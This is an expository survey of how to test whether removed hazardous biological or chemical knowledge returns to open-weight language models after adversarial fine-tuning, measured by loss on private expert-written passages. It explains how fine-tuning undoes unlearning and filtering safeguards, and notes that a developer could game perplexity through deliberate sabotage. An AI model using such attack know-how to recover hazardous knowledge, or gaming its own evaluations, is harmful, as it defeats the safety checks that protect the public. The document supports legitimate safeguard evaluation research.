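# Measuring recovered hazardous knowledge by the likelihood of private text

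## How a model is scored on private text without generating an answer

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts an enormous body of text well, and the model learns facts in the process. Some of this knowledge is dangerous, because web pages and scientific papers contain material that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Some developers now try to keep such knowledge out of their models or remove it afterwards. A likelihood test checks whether the removal holds. An evaluator alters the model as an attacker would, then measures how well it predicts hazardous passages that experts wrote for the test and never published. The model doesn't generate an answer, so nobody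 has to grade one.

### Safeguards and tampering

The test matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what users ask and block some of it. Once the weights are published, the developer loses that control, and no one can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes later users' freedom to modify the model as the defining problem of open-weight safety.

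*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker more exactly, as someone with unrestricted access to the weights and a limited computing budget, enough for perhaps 500 steps of further training. It excludes anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the original training budget, since that person could train a model with no safeguard.

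Developers can act before or after training. Data filtering removes text about the target domain (the subject whose knowledge the safeguard should remove) before the model trains on it. OpenAI did some filtering for the open-weight model it released in 2025, aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Unlearning changes a finished model to remove chosen knowledge. The simplest form, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on target-domain text, so that each update makes the text less probable. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations on target-domain text and holds them steady on all other text.

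People worry most about adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on target-domain text to restore what the safeguard removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

Such fast recovery suggests that unlearning never removed the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them, mainly in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining text contained no information about that fifth, so any accuracy the model regained above guessing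 had to come from information still in the weights. In their main tests, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would look the same had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

A good score at release is therefore weak evidence. The evaluator needs to score the model after tampering, and the usual methods work poorly for hazardous subjects.

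### The trouble with grading answers

The obvious approach is graded generation, in which the tampered model answers a question and a person or another model grades the answer. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, did this with a harmless subject. They fine-tuned a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter on 8,000 sentences from the novels (about a tenth of the series), then had GPT-4 rate how much knowledge of the books its continuations showed. Its score was close to that of the model before it was trained to forget.

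If the same procedure were applied to pathogens instead of wizards, it would produce weapons-relevant text that someone has to store and judge. Judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes a person who already knows how it works, and that person also needs a clearance where governments classify the material.

Graded answers also depend on more than knowledge, since a model may hold a fact and refuse to state it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, scores open-ended answers against a rubric and treats knowledge, refusal and harm as separate quantities, because a harm score covers only the responses a model gives. An automated judge saves the experts' time but can fail on fine-tuned models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), models fine-tuned on tests with one-word or one-letter answers then answered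 safety questions with single characters. Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, marked many of these replies unsafe, though they were incoherent rather than harmful. Tampering is itself fine-tuning, so evaluators of tampered models should expect the same problem.

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a grader and without the model writing dangerous text. The standard set is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* credits it to a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) still uses WMDP accuracy to measure how much target knowledge a model has after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. But WMDP is a proxy by design. Tamirisa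 and colleagues explain that its questions test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, on the theory that a model without the related knowledge will lack the hazardous knowledge too.

A model can also pick the correct letter without knowing the answer. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the WMDP answers that unlearned models got right again after recovery attempts. Only 40–47% of these answers appeared genuine; the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised WMDP accuracy for five of the six unlearning methods, though it taught no biology. Hidden knowledge may have resurfaced, but for one of the five, general ability also rose, which could also explain the gain.

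### From token probabilities to a loss

A likelihood test asks no question. The evaluator feeds a finished passage into the model, which produces, at every position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary given everything before that point. The evaluator looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the passage, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over all positions:

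loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

Here N is the number of tokens, and lower loss means better prediction. The model predicts each token from the expert's preceding text, not from its own earlier guesses, so one bad prediction does not affect later ones as it can when a model writes freely. Refusal does not directly affect the loss, because the model does not generate a response.

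Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, so the total is 7 bits and the loss is 1.75 bits per token. Most software uses natural logarithms, which give the same loss as about 1.21 nats per token (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits).

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also points to the old equivalence between prediction and compression. An ideal code built on the model's probabilities could compress the passage to those 7 bits. A model that has the relevant knowledge can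 compress an expert's text further because it assigns the text a higher probability.

Per-token figures are hard to compare across model families because different families split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits the same passage into five tokens and also has a total loss of 7 bits. It predicts the passage as well as the first model, but its loss is 1.4 bits per token and its perplexity is about 2.6. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the passage in bytes. If the passage is 20 bytes long, both models score 7/20, or 0.35 bits per byte.

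This problem appears in real data. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports perplexities on the same test items of 26 to 51 for six Qwen 2.5 models and 78 to 169 for three Gemma 2 models. It attributes the gap to architecture and tokenizers, and compares each model only with itself. Dividing by the number of tokens does no harm when every model shares a tokenizer, as in the experiments in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). That condition holds when comparing a model before and after tampering, but not when comparing it with a reference model from another family.

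This score is called the passage likelihood. It covers a whole passage with no question before it, whereas answer likelihood covers only the tokens of a reference answer that follows a question.

### Two ways to state recovery

A loss of 2.15 on an expert's passage means little on its own, because some passages are hard to predict even with the relevant knowledge. The evaluator also needs a reference model, which is a comparable model without the safeguard. Its loss on the same passages marks full recovery. Glarou and Jaggi train their reference model on the unfiltered text, with the same architecture and number of steps as the safeguarded model.

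One summary is the recovered fraction, the share of the gap between safeguarded model and reference model that tampering closes:

recovered fraction = (safeguarded loss − tampered loss) / (safeguarded loss − reference loss)

If the safeguarded model has a loss of 2.60, the tampered model 2.15 and the reference model 2.00, tampering has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.60, or 75%. The unit cancels, so bits and nats give the same percentage. If these losses are in nats, the corresponding perplexities are about 13.5, 8.6 and 7.4, and the same formula gives 80%. A report of a recovered fraction therefore has to state whether it was calculated from loss or perplexity.

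The fraction also depends heavily on how far the safeguard raised the loss. If a harsher safeguard raised it to 10.00 and tampering again lowered it to 2.15, the recovered fraction would be 7.85/8.00, or 98%, although the tampered model would predict the passages exactly as well as in the earlier example. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the tampered model is should therefore also report the remaining gap, which is 0.15 in both cases.

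The recovered fraction differs from the "Recovery Rate" of Deeb and Roger, the source of the 88% above. The Recovery Rate is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy, both measured after retraining. It does not account for a starting score or correct for guessing. On four-option questions where the original model scores 75%, a model that guessed at random would still have a Recovery Rate of 33%.

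The other summary, tokens to parity, measures how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to bring the safeguarded model's loss down to the reference model's. The evaluator fine-tunes the safeguarded model on target-domain text, measures its loss on the test passages at regular intervals, and plots that loss against the number of fine-tuning tokens. Tokens to parity is the number of tokens at which the curve first reaches a horizontal line marking the reference model's loss. In the example, the curve might start at 2.60, fall to 2.15 after one million tokens and reach the reference model's loss of 2.00 after three million, so tokens to parity would be three million.

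Glarou and Jaggi measure the loss after every 40,960-token training step, which is fine-grained for a slow recovery but rather coarse for one that takes two or three steps. They also search over learning rates and keep the one that reaches parity soonest for each model. Without that search, a poorly tuned attack would make a weak safeguard look strong. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also use the reference model's loss as the target, but they measure how much more compute a model trained on filtered data needs to reach it.

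The recovered fraction and tokens to parity can rank safeguards differently. The recovered fraction measures how much knowledge an attacker recovers with a fixed number of tokens, while tokens to parity measures how many tokens the attacker needs to reach parity. If the attacker never reaches parity in the evaluation, the evaluator has only a lower bound on the tokens needed but can still compute the recovered fraction.

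Neither figure distinguishes knowledge that was hidden in the weights from knowledge newly learned from the fine-tuning text. Deeb and Roger make this criticism of relearning time, an older measure that counts the fine-tuning steps needed to regain accuracy. They argue that a step count is meaningful only when compared with the count for a model that never had the knowledge, and that such a model is expensive to obtain. They add that some safeguards are designed simply to slow fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi address the first point by training a filtered model at every size and dividing each model's tokens to parity by the filtered model's. A ratio near 1 means that the attacker needs about as much text as for a model originally trained on very little text about the subject.

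An evaluator who cannot run that comparison is better protected by the split that Deeb and Roger used, in which the fine-tuning text comes from the target domain but leaves out the facts in the test passages. This split is harder to make with hazardous material than with dates, because one step of a protocol often implies the next.

### Why the passages stay private

If the passages had been on the web, a low loss could mean either that the model had learned the subject or that it had memorized the wording. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) links low loss to memorization. In its experiments, a Llama 2 model trained repeatedly on short medical texts and then had to complete each one from its first half. The texts it completed best also had the lowest perplexity in the fine-tuned model. Their perplexity in the original model showed no such relation, so the low perplexity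 after fine-tuning reflected exposure to those particular sentences.

Public tests tend to leak into training data over time. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) gives training leakage as one reason, along with flawed tests.

A model cannot achieve a low loss on unpublished text by having memorized the passage. The low loss can come from facts that the model learned from differently worded sources, which is what the evaluator wants to detect. It can also come from familiarity with the way such documents are phrased, so a careful test adds harmless control passages with the same style, format and length. Outside the field of hazards, loss on private text has already been measured on a large scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining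 loss*, analyze figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

The passages are also kept private because they are dangerous. Their owner can download an open-weight model, run it on an isolated machine and publish only one average per model. The individual token probabilities should stay private, because the model is public and anyone could use them to check guesses at the text word by word. An average over many passages reveals almost nothing about the text.

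Scoring is harder to arrange for a model with closed weights, because either the evaluator has to trust the company with the private passages or the company has to trust the evaluator with the weights.

### What the test requires, and who has run it

The evaluator must tamper with the model and read its probabilities, which a chat window doesn't allow. Doing both requires either the model's weights or an interface that can fine-tune the model and return the probability of each token in a supplied text.

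Experts in the hazardous subject still have to write the passages, but they do this once instead of marking the output of every model after every attack. The passages must also depend on details that a general reader of science could not supply, or the loss will mostly measure the model's fluency.

The reference model may be the hardest thing to get. After unlearning, the developer can use the model from before. After data filtering, the developer has to train a second, otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text, and few would pay to do this for a large model. The second model also contains the knowledge that the filter kept out, so someone has to guard it.

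No published study appears to have scored tampered models on private hazardous passages written by experts. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, is probably the nearest. The researchers filtered real material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data and trained matched pairs of models with and without the filter, which gave them reference models. But they measured harmful knowledge with WMDP questions. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, a loss of one third of the margin above chance. They used perplexity only to score harmless prose and code, and left recovery by fine-tuning to future work.

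One method tested in the same study uses loss on weapons text to find harmful documents. It compares an ordinary model with one specialized in weapons material through fine-tuning or prompting, and flags a document if the specialized model's perplexity on it is much lower. This method uses a known difference between models to classify text, whereas a recovery test uses text of known content to classify a model.

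The removal studies that measure loss use stand-ins for hazardous knowledge: medicine, general biology, invented authors, or viral genomes instead of prose. Glarou and Jaggi, who use medicine, say their results do not establish the same trends for hazardous capabilities. How the measure would behave on private hazardous text must therefore be inferred from these studies, and the strength of that inference depends on how well loss matched what the models could answer or do in each one.

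## OpenAI's private code: does lower loss mean more capability?

OpenAI tracks its models by their loss on text that only it holds, which is close to a likelihood test without the tampering. In November 2026, Pachocki published the results for OpenAI's base models. A base model has gone through only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then add post-training, which teaches the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and reason through problems. Readers can use the results to compare loss on private text with what a series of well-known models could do, but not to judge whether a safeguard holds, because nobody had removed knowledge from these models.

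### The record and its bend

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats per token. This means GPT-3.5 gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and the newest models give it 45% or a little more.

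Large changes in ability came with this seemingly small gain. Stanciuc links the successive drops in loss to fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's strongest claim, that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be.

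*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, records Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People matched capabilities to losses only after seeing what each model could do. Likewise, an evaluator who measures loss on hazardous passages can't look up the loss at which a model becomes useful to a weapon-maker. This is another reason to compare the model with a reference model whose abilities are known.

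METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined how fast the loss was falling. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.088 would take four years at the earlier rate and less than seven months at the later one.

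To explain the bend, a forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep line partly reflects catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artifact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The same post also warns that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the code into fewer tokens, the later losses look too high and the chart understates progress up to 2025.

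Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a later METR note that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, did not. METR proposes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output before they answer. It presents this as a hypothesis, in a format reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they achieve when given room to reason.

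### The same loss with different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss of a base model does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, and much of the recent progress came from there. A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index called AECI:

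| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with the idea that loss measures capability, because it predicts the code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but different index scores, though the differences are smaller (130, 133 and 140).

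The gap is even wider over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

How much this damages a test for recovered knowledge depends on what the extra ability consists of. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training makes that knowledge accessible, and the surrounding software helps apply it to a task. If that is roughly right, a base model's loss measures the knowledge from pretraining, which is also what data filtering and unlearning are meant to remove. o3 may have little more knowledge than GPT-4o but use it far better. A low loss on hazardous passages would then show that the knowledge is present, but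 not how well a particular attacker could use it. An attacker who adds good post-training could get more out of a model than its loss suggests.

### The correlation across many models

A table of four models can show that exceptions exist, but it takes a larger collection to show how common they are. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 public models from different organizations on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how well the models compressed recent text from each area, in bits per character so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Average benchmark scores fell in almost a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95. They included only base models because they considered fine-tuned models no longer general-purpose compressors of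 text.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, had tighter control because they trained their own models, keeping the training text, tokenizer and architecture fixed. Models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well on a task when their losses were equal, however long each had trained. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. A tampered model could behave the same way, with its loss on hazardous text falling for some time before it answers more questions correctly. The loss would then give an earlier warning than a benchmark, and a benchmark score at chance would be poor evidence that the model had recovered no hazardous knowledge.

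Both studies predate most reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* extended the comparison to 2026 with 19 open-weight reasoning models, released over 18 months and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted for tokenizers, on text that appeared after every model's training data ended. A linear formula based on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

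Huang and colleagues' correlation of −0.95 also means that loss alone accounted for about 90% of the variation, whereas Ivanov had to include the date as well to reach that figure. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that improvement would have happened even if loss had stayed the same. Ivanov doubts whether the same proportion applies to closed models.

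Ivanov's data also help with Ord's objection to OpenAI's choice of text, which was that loss on code confounds the record because developers have emphasized code more in recent models. Ivanov used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made from three datasets, and the main result barely changed across them. Results were less consistent across the individual datasets. A set of hazardous passages is narrower than any of Ivanov's mixtures and would probably behave more like a single dataset, so the evaluator needs enough passages, from enough writers, that a few unusual ones don't dominate the average.

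### Why one altered model can break the pattern

Base models differ mainly in how much and how well they were trained. More or better training improves both prediction and benchmark scores, so the two correlate. But someone who alters a single model can change one without changing the other, and a correlation across 30 unaltered models doesn't rule that out.

A model's loss can rise while its capability stays the same. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. For a milder example, suppose an alteration leaves a model unchanged except that it gives one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8 nats, and the average loss rises by nearly 0.14, a large part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's newest models. In a comment on Davidmanheim's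 post, Zach Stein-Perlman expects that a developer could easily raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be simple.

Private passages make deliberate sabotage harder because the developer cannot train against text it has never seen. But unlearning can unintentionally have an effect similar to sabotage. Gradient ascent can teach a model to avoid the wording of target-domain documents while leaving the facts in its weights. The model's loss on the private passages then starts high because their wording resembles the text it learned to avoid. When a short round of fine-tuning lowers the loss again, the model may have recovered little more than a writing style.

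Chat training, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, also changes the loss on raw text. It makes a model favour one way of replying, which raises the loss sharply when the text is worded differently. Suppose experts word a fact in two ways equally often. A base model that gives each wording a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats at that point. If chat training moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is 0.05 nats when the expert uses the favoured wording and 3.0 when the expert uses the other. The average is about 1.52 nats, more than double the base model's loss, although the model's knowledge has not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a related change on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match much worse.

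A safeguarded chat model needs to be compared with a reference model that went through the same chat training. If an evaluator used a base model instead, they would count part of the effect of chat training as removed knowledge. Fine-tuning on plain documents would then undo some of that effect, which would look like recovered knowledge.

The opposite failure is a low loss in a model that rarely produces the right answer. This can happen because, during scoring, the model predicts each word with the expert's preceding words in view. A medical passage might name a patient's condition and the drug that the doctor chose, and the model might then give the correct dose a probability of 0.8. Asked how to treat the same patient, it might propose a different drug and never mention the dose. The model has learned the correct dose, but it produces it only when someone else has already chosen the drug.

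Likelihood can also miss knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models factual questions and collected many correct and incorrect answers to each. They measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, using first the model's output probabilities and then a small classifier that read its internal activations. The classifier's ranking was better by an average of 40% in relative terms. In some cases it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer almost certainly has a very low likelihood too. Low loss after tampering is therefore stronger evidence that a model has the knowledge than high loss is that it lacks it.

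### Ten details in a row

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team that built GPT-4.5 preferred loss to task benchmarks as a metric, and that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. One reason is that the probabilities of the steps in a long task multiply, so a small gain on each step can produce a large gain on the whole task.

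Suppose a procedure contains ten critical details, such as quantities or durations, and a model has a loss of 1 nat on each. It gives each correct detail a probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the probability that it produces all ten is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If the loss on each detail falls to 0.1 nat, the probability of each rises to about 0.90 and the probability of all ten rises to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The details need not be independent, since each probability already takes the preceding text into account, but the calculation assumes that the text between the details is in the expert's wording.

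Averaging the loss over a passage can almost hide this change. The ten details together account for a difference of 9 nats, which lowers the average loss over 600 tokens by 0.015, about half the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the table above. A tampered model whose average loss is still 0.15 above its reference model's, as in the earlier worked example, has a total gap of 90 nats over the same 600 tokens. That gap could come entirely from phrasing, with every critical detail recovered, or a good share of it could come from the details. The average is the same in both cases, but an evaluator can distinguish them by marking the critical tokens in advance and reporting their loss separately.

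These probabilities don't directly estimate how useful a model would be. A correct answer can use different words, such as "half an hour" instead of "30 minutes", and a different procedure may work equally well, so the chance of a correct answer can be far higher than the chance of the expert's exact tokens. The result also depends on how tokens are chosen. If the model always outputs the most probable token, and the correct detail is the most probable option at each of the ten points, it will get all ten right every time, even if each has a probability of only 0.37. An attacker can also sample thousands of answers from a weaker model, but recognizing the correct one requires some of the expertise the attacker lacks.

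## Biology removed from a Wikipedia model: recovery measured by loss alone

OpenAI's loss record comes from models from which nobody had tried to remove knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small language model and then fine-tuned it back in. They measured both steps by the model's loss on 5,000 held-out Wikipedia articles about biology. Biology is a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and the articles are public, but the experiment otherwise has the parts that a test on private hazardous text would need, including a reference model trained on all the data.

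### Keeping biology in a removable part of the network

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network for the target domain before training. The researchers trained their main model, which has 254 million parameters in 16 layers, on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the roughly 3.7 billion tokens as biology. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 4,096 hidden units, which process each position separately. SGTM reserves one head and 64 units per layer. On biology articles, the whole network makes predictions, but only the reserved part learns from them. On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set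 the reserved parameters to zero to delete any biology knowledge stored there.

Most of the other articles are used to train the whole network because labels are imperfect. An article about medicine can contain a lot of biology, which stays in the training data if a filter keeps the article. Under SGTM, the reserved parameters specialize in the target domain and then tend to absorb unlabelled target text too. In a smaller model, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled target text changed the reserved parameters much more than other text did.

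They compared SGTM with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They also applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activations, to the unfiltered model.

### How much text brings the biology back

The attack was adversarial fine-tuning of every parameter on text that was half biology. Shilov and colleagues counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed before its biology loss fell to that of the unfiltered model. This count is called tokens to parity. The last column below shows each count divided by the count for strict filtering.

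| Safeguard | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens to parity | Relative to strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

The Wikipedia corpus contains about 137 million tokens of biology, and the attacker needed two-thirds that much biology text to undo SGTM or the strict filter. The attack looks much smaller when measured in steps. It fits within the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues allow their attacker, but only because each step here uses about half a million tokens. A step count is therefore not very informative without the batch size.

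The gap between RMU and the rest is too large to be measurement error. However, Shilov and colleagues report only one RMU setting (250 steps, changing weights in three of the 16 layers), and a harsher one might have lasted longer. The gap between SGTM and weak filtering is less certain. All four step counts are multiples of 25, and if the researchers measured the loss every 25 steps, SGTM beat weak filtering by a single measurement.

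A fixed attack gives a similar ranking. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested GRAM, a successor to SGTM that gives each of several subjects its own removable module. In one experiment the subjects were topics of children's stories, and the attacker had 75 steps on 128 samples from each removed topic. The paper reports each loss as a compute ratio, the share of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss, so 1 means full recovery. The attack raised the ratio from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering and from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a model's predictions on target text towards equal probabilities for all tokens, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

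### Less biology, or a worse model?

After the deletion, the SGTM model had a slightly higher loss on general articles than either filtered model. A generally weaker model might relearn any subject slowly, which would make SGTM look more robust than it is.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether SGTM recovered slowly because it was a weaker model overall. They compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, saved when their loss on general articles was about the same as SGTM's or slightly worse (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one). They fine-tuned both checkpoints on biology as before. SGTM took about as many steps to reach parity as the weakly filtered checkpoint, and its biology loss stayed above that of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. The kind of weakness that comes from stopping training early therefore doesn't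 explain the slow recovery, but removing parts of a model may weaken it in some other way.

SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that SGTM had erased some of the biology only superficially.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models of the same design on the same corpus and applied ordinary unlearning to them. They stopped each run soon after its biology loss passed that of a model trained without the biology articles, on the grounds that any further rise reflects damage to the model. SGTM starts with a higher biology loss than both filtered models, so by this stricter rule the excess is damage. The rule may be too harsh on SGTM, because even the strict filter leaves some biology in articles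 about other subjects, and a method that absorbs this biology could have a higher loss without being damaged. But the fast early drop in loss suggests that at least part of the excess was damage that a little training repaired.

A recovered fraction calculated from SGTM's high starting loss would count the repair as recovered biology. The number of tokens to parity is a safer measure here, because the target loss is the same for every model and the curves had merged before they reached it.

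### Correcting for words that became improbable

Deleting parameters can also raise the loss for a reason that has little to do with knowledge. At each position, the network gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Deleting the reserved part may leave the scores of biology words far too low everywhere, possibly so low that the network predicts these words worse than random guessing would. The loss on biology would then be very large, but a crude adjustment of the scores would remove much of it.

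Shilov and colleagues make that adjustment before they measure, and call it logit calibration. After the deletion they add one number, a bias, to the score of each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. A given entry gets the same bias at every position in every text. They then train the biases to minimize

loss on target text + 100 × loss on other text

and report the loss with the biases in place. Every model gets the same treatment. Even the filtered models, which had no labelled biology in training, get biases fitted with full access to biology text.

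Suppose "ribosome" is a single token, and after the deletion the model gives it a probability of one in a million where it belongs, for a loss of 13.8 nats. Adding a bias of 5 to its logit multiplies the word's odds by about 148 and lowers the loss to 8.8, but it raises the odds by the same factor in an article about football. Calibration can therefore correct how often the model predicts the word overall, but it can't add knowledge of where the word belongs. This makes a loss that stays high after calibration better evidence of missing knowledge than a high raw loss.

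The factor of 100 keeps the correction small. A set of biases that raises the loss on other text by 0.01 nats per token must lower the loss on biology by at least 1 nat per token to be worthwhile. This protects general performance, as the researchers intended, but it also allows some of the artificial suppression to remain after calibration.

A constant bias also can't correct suppression that depends on context, such as when gradient ascent has trained a model to avoid biology words only in biology articles. Raising those words' scores everywhere would improve predictions in biology articles but worsen them in others, so the fitted bias would barely change the scores, and the model would appear to lack knowledge when it was only avoiding the words. Calibration suits methods that delete parameters, but evaluators shouldn't expect it to make loss a reliable measure for unlearning in general.

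The evaluator has to fit the biases on text other than the private hazardous passages used for testing, since 50,257 adjustable numbers could otherwise fit the vocabulary of a few hundred passages. Setting some private passages aside for this is expensive when experts have to write every one. Published papers from the same field would probably work instead, because the biases only need to reflect how often words occur.

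### Which tokens carry the loss

A few tokens with extreme losses can also raise the average while the rest of the text stays as easy to predict as before. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues plotted the distribution of calibrated losses over all the tokens in the biology test articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered and unfiltered models, and no long tail of extreme ones. This rules out the simplest failure, in which a few nearly unpredictable tokens produce the whole rise in average loss.

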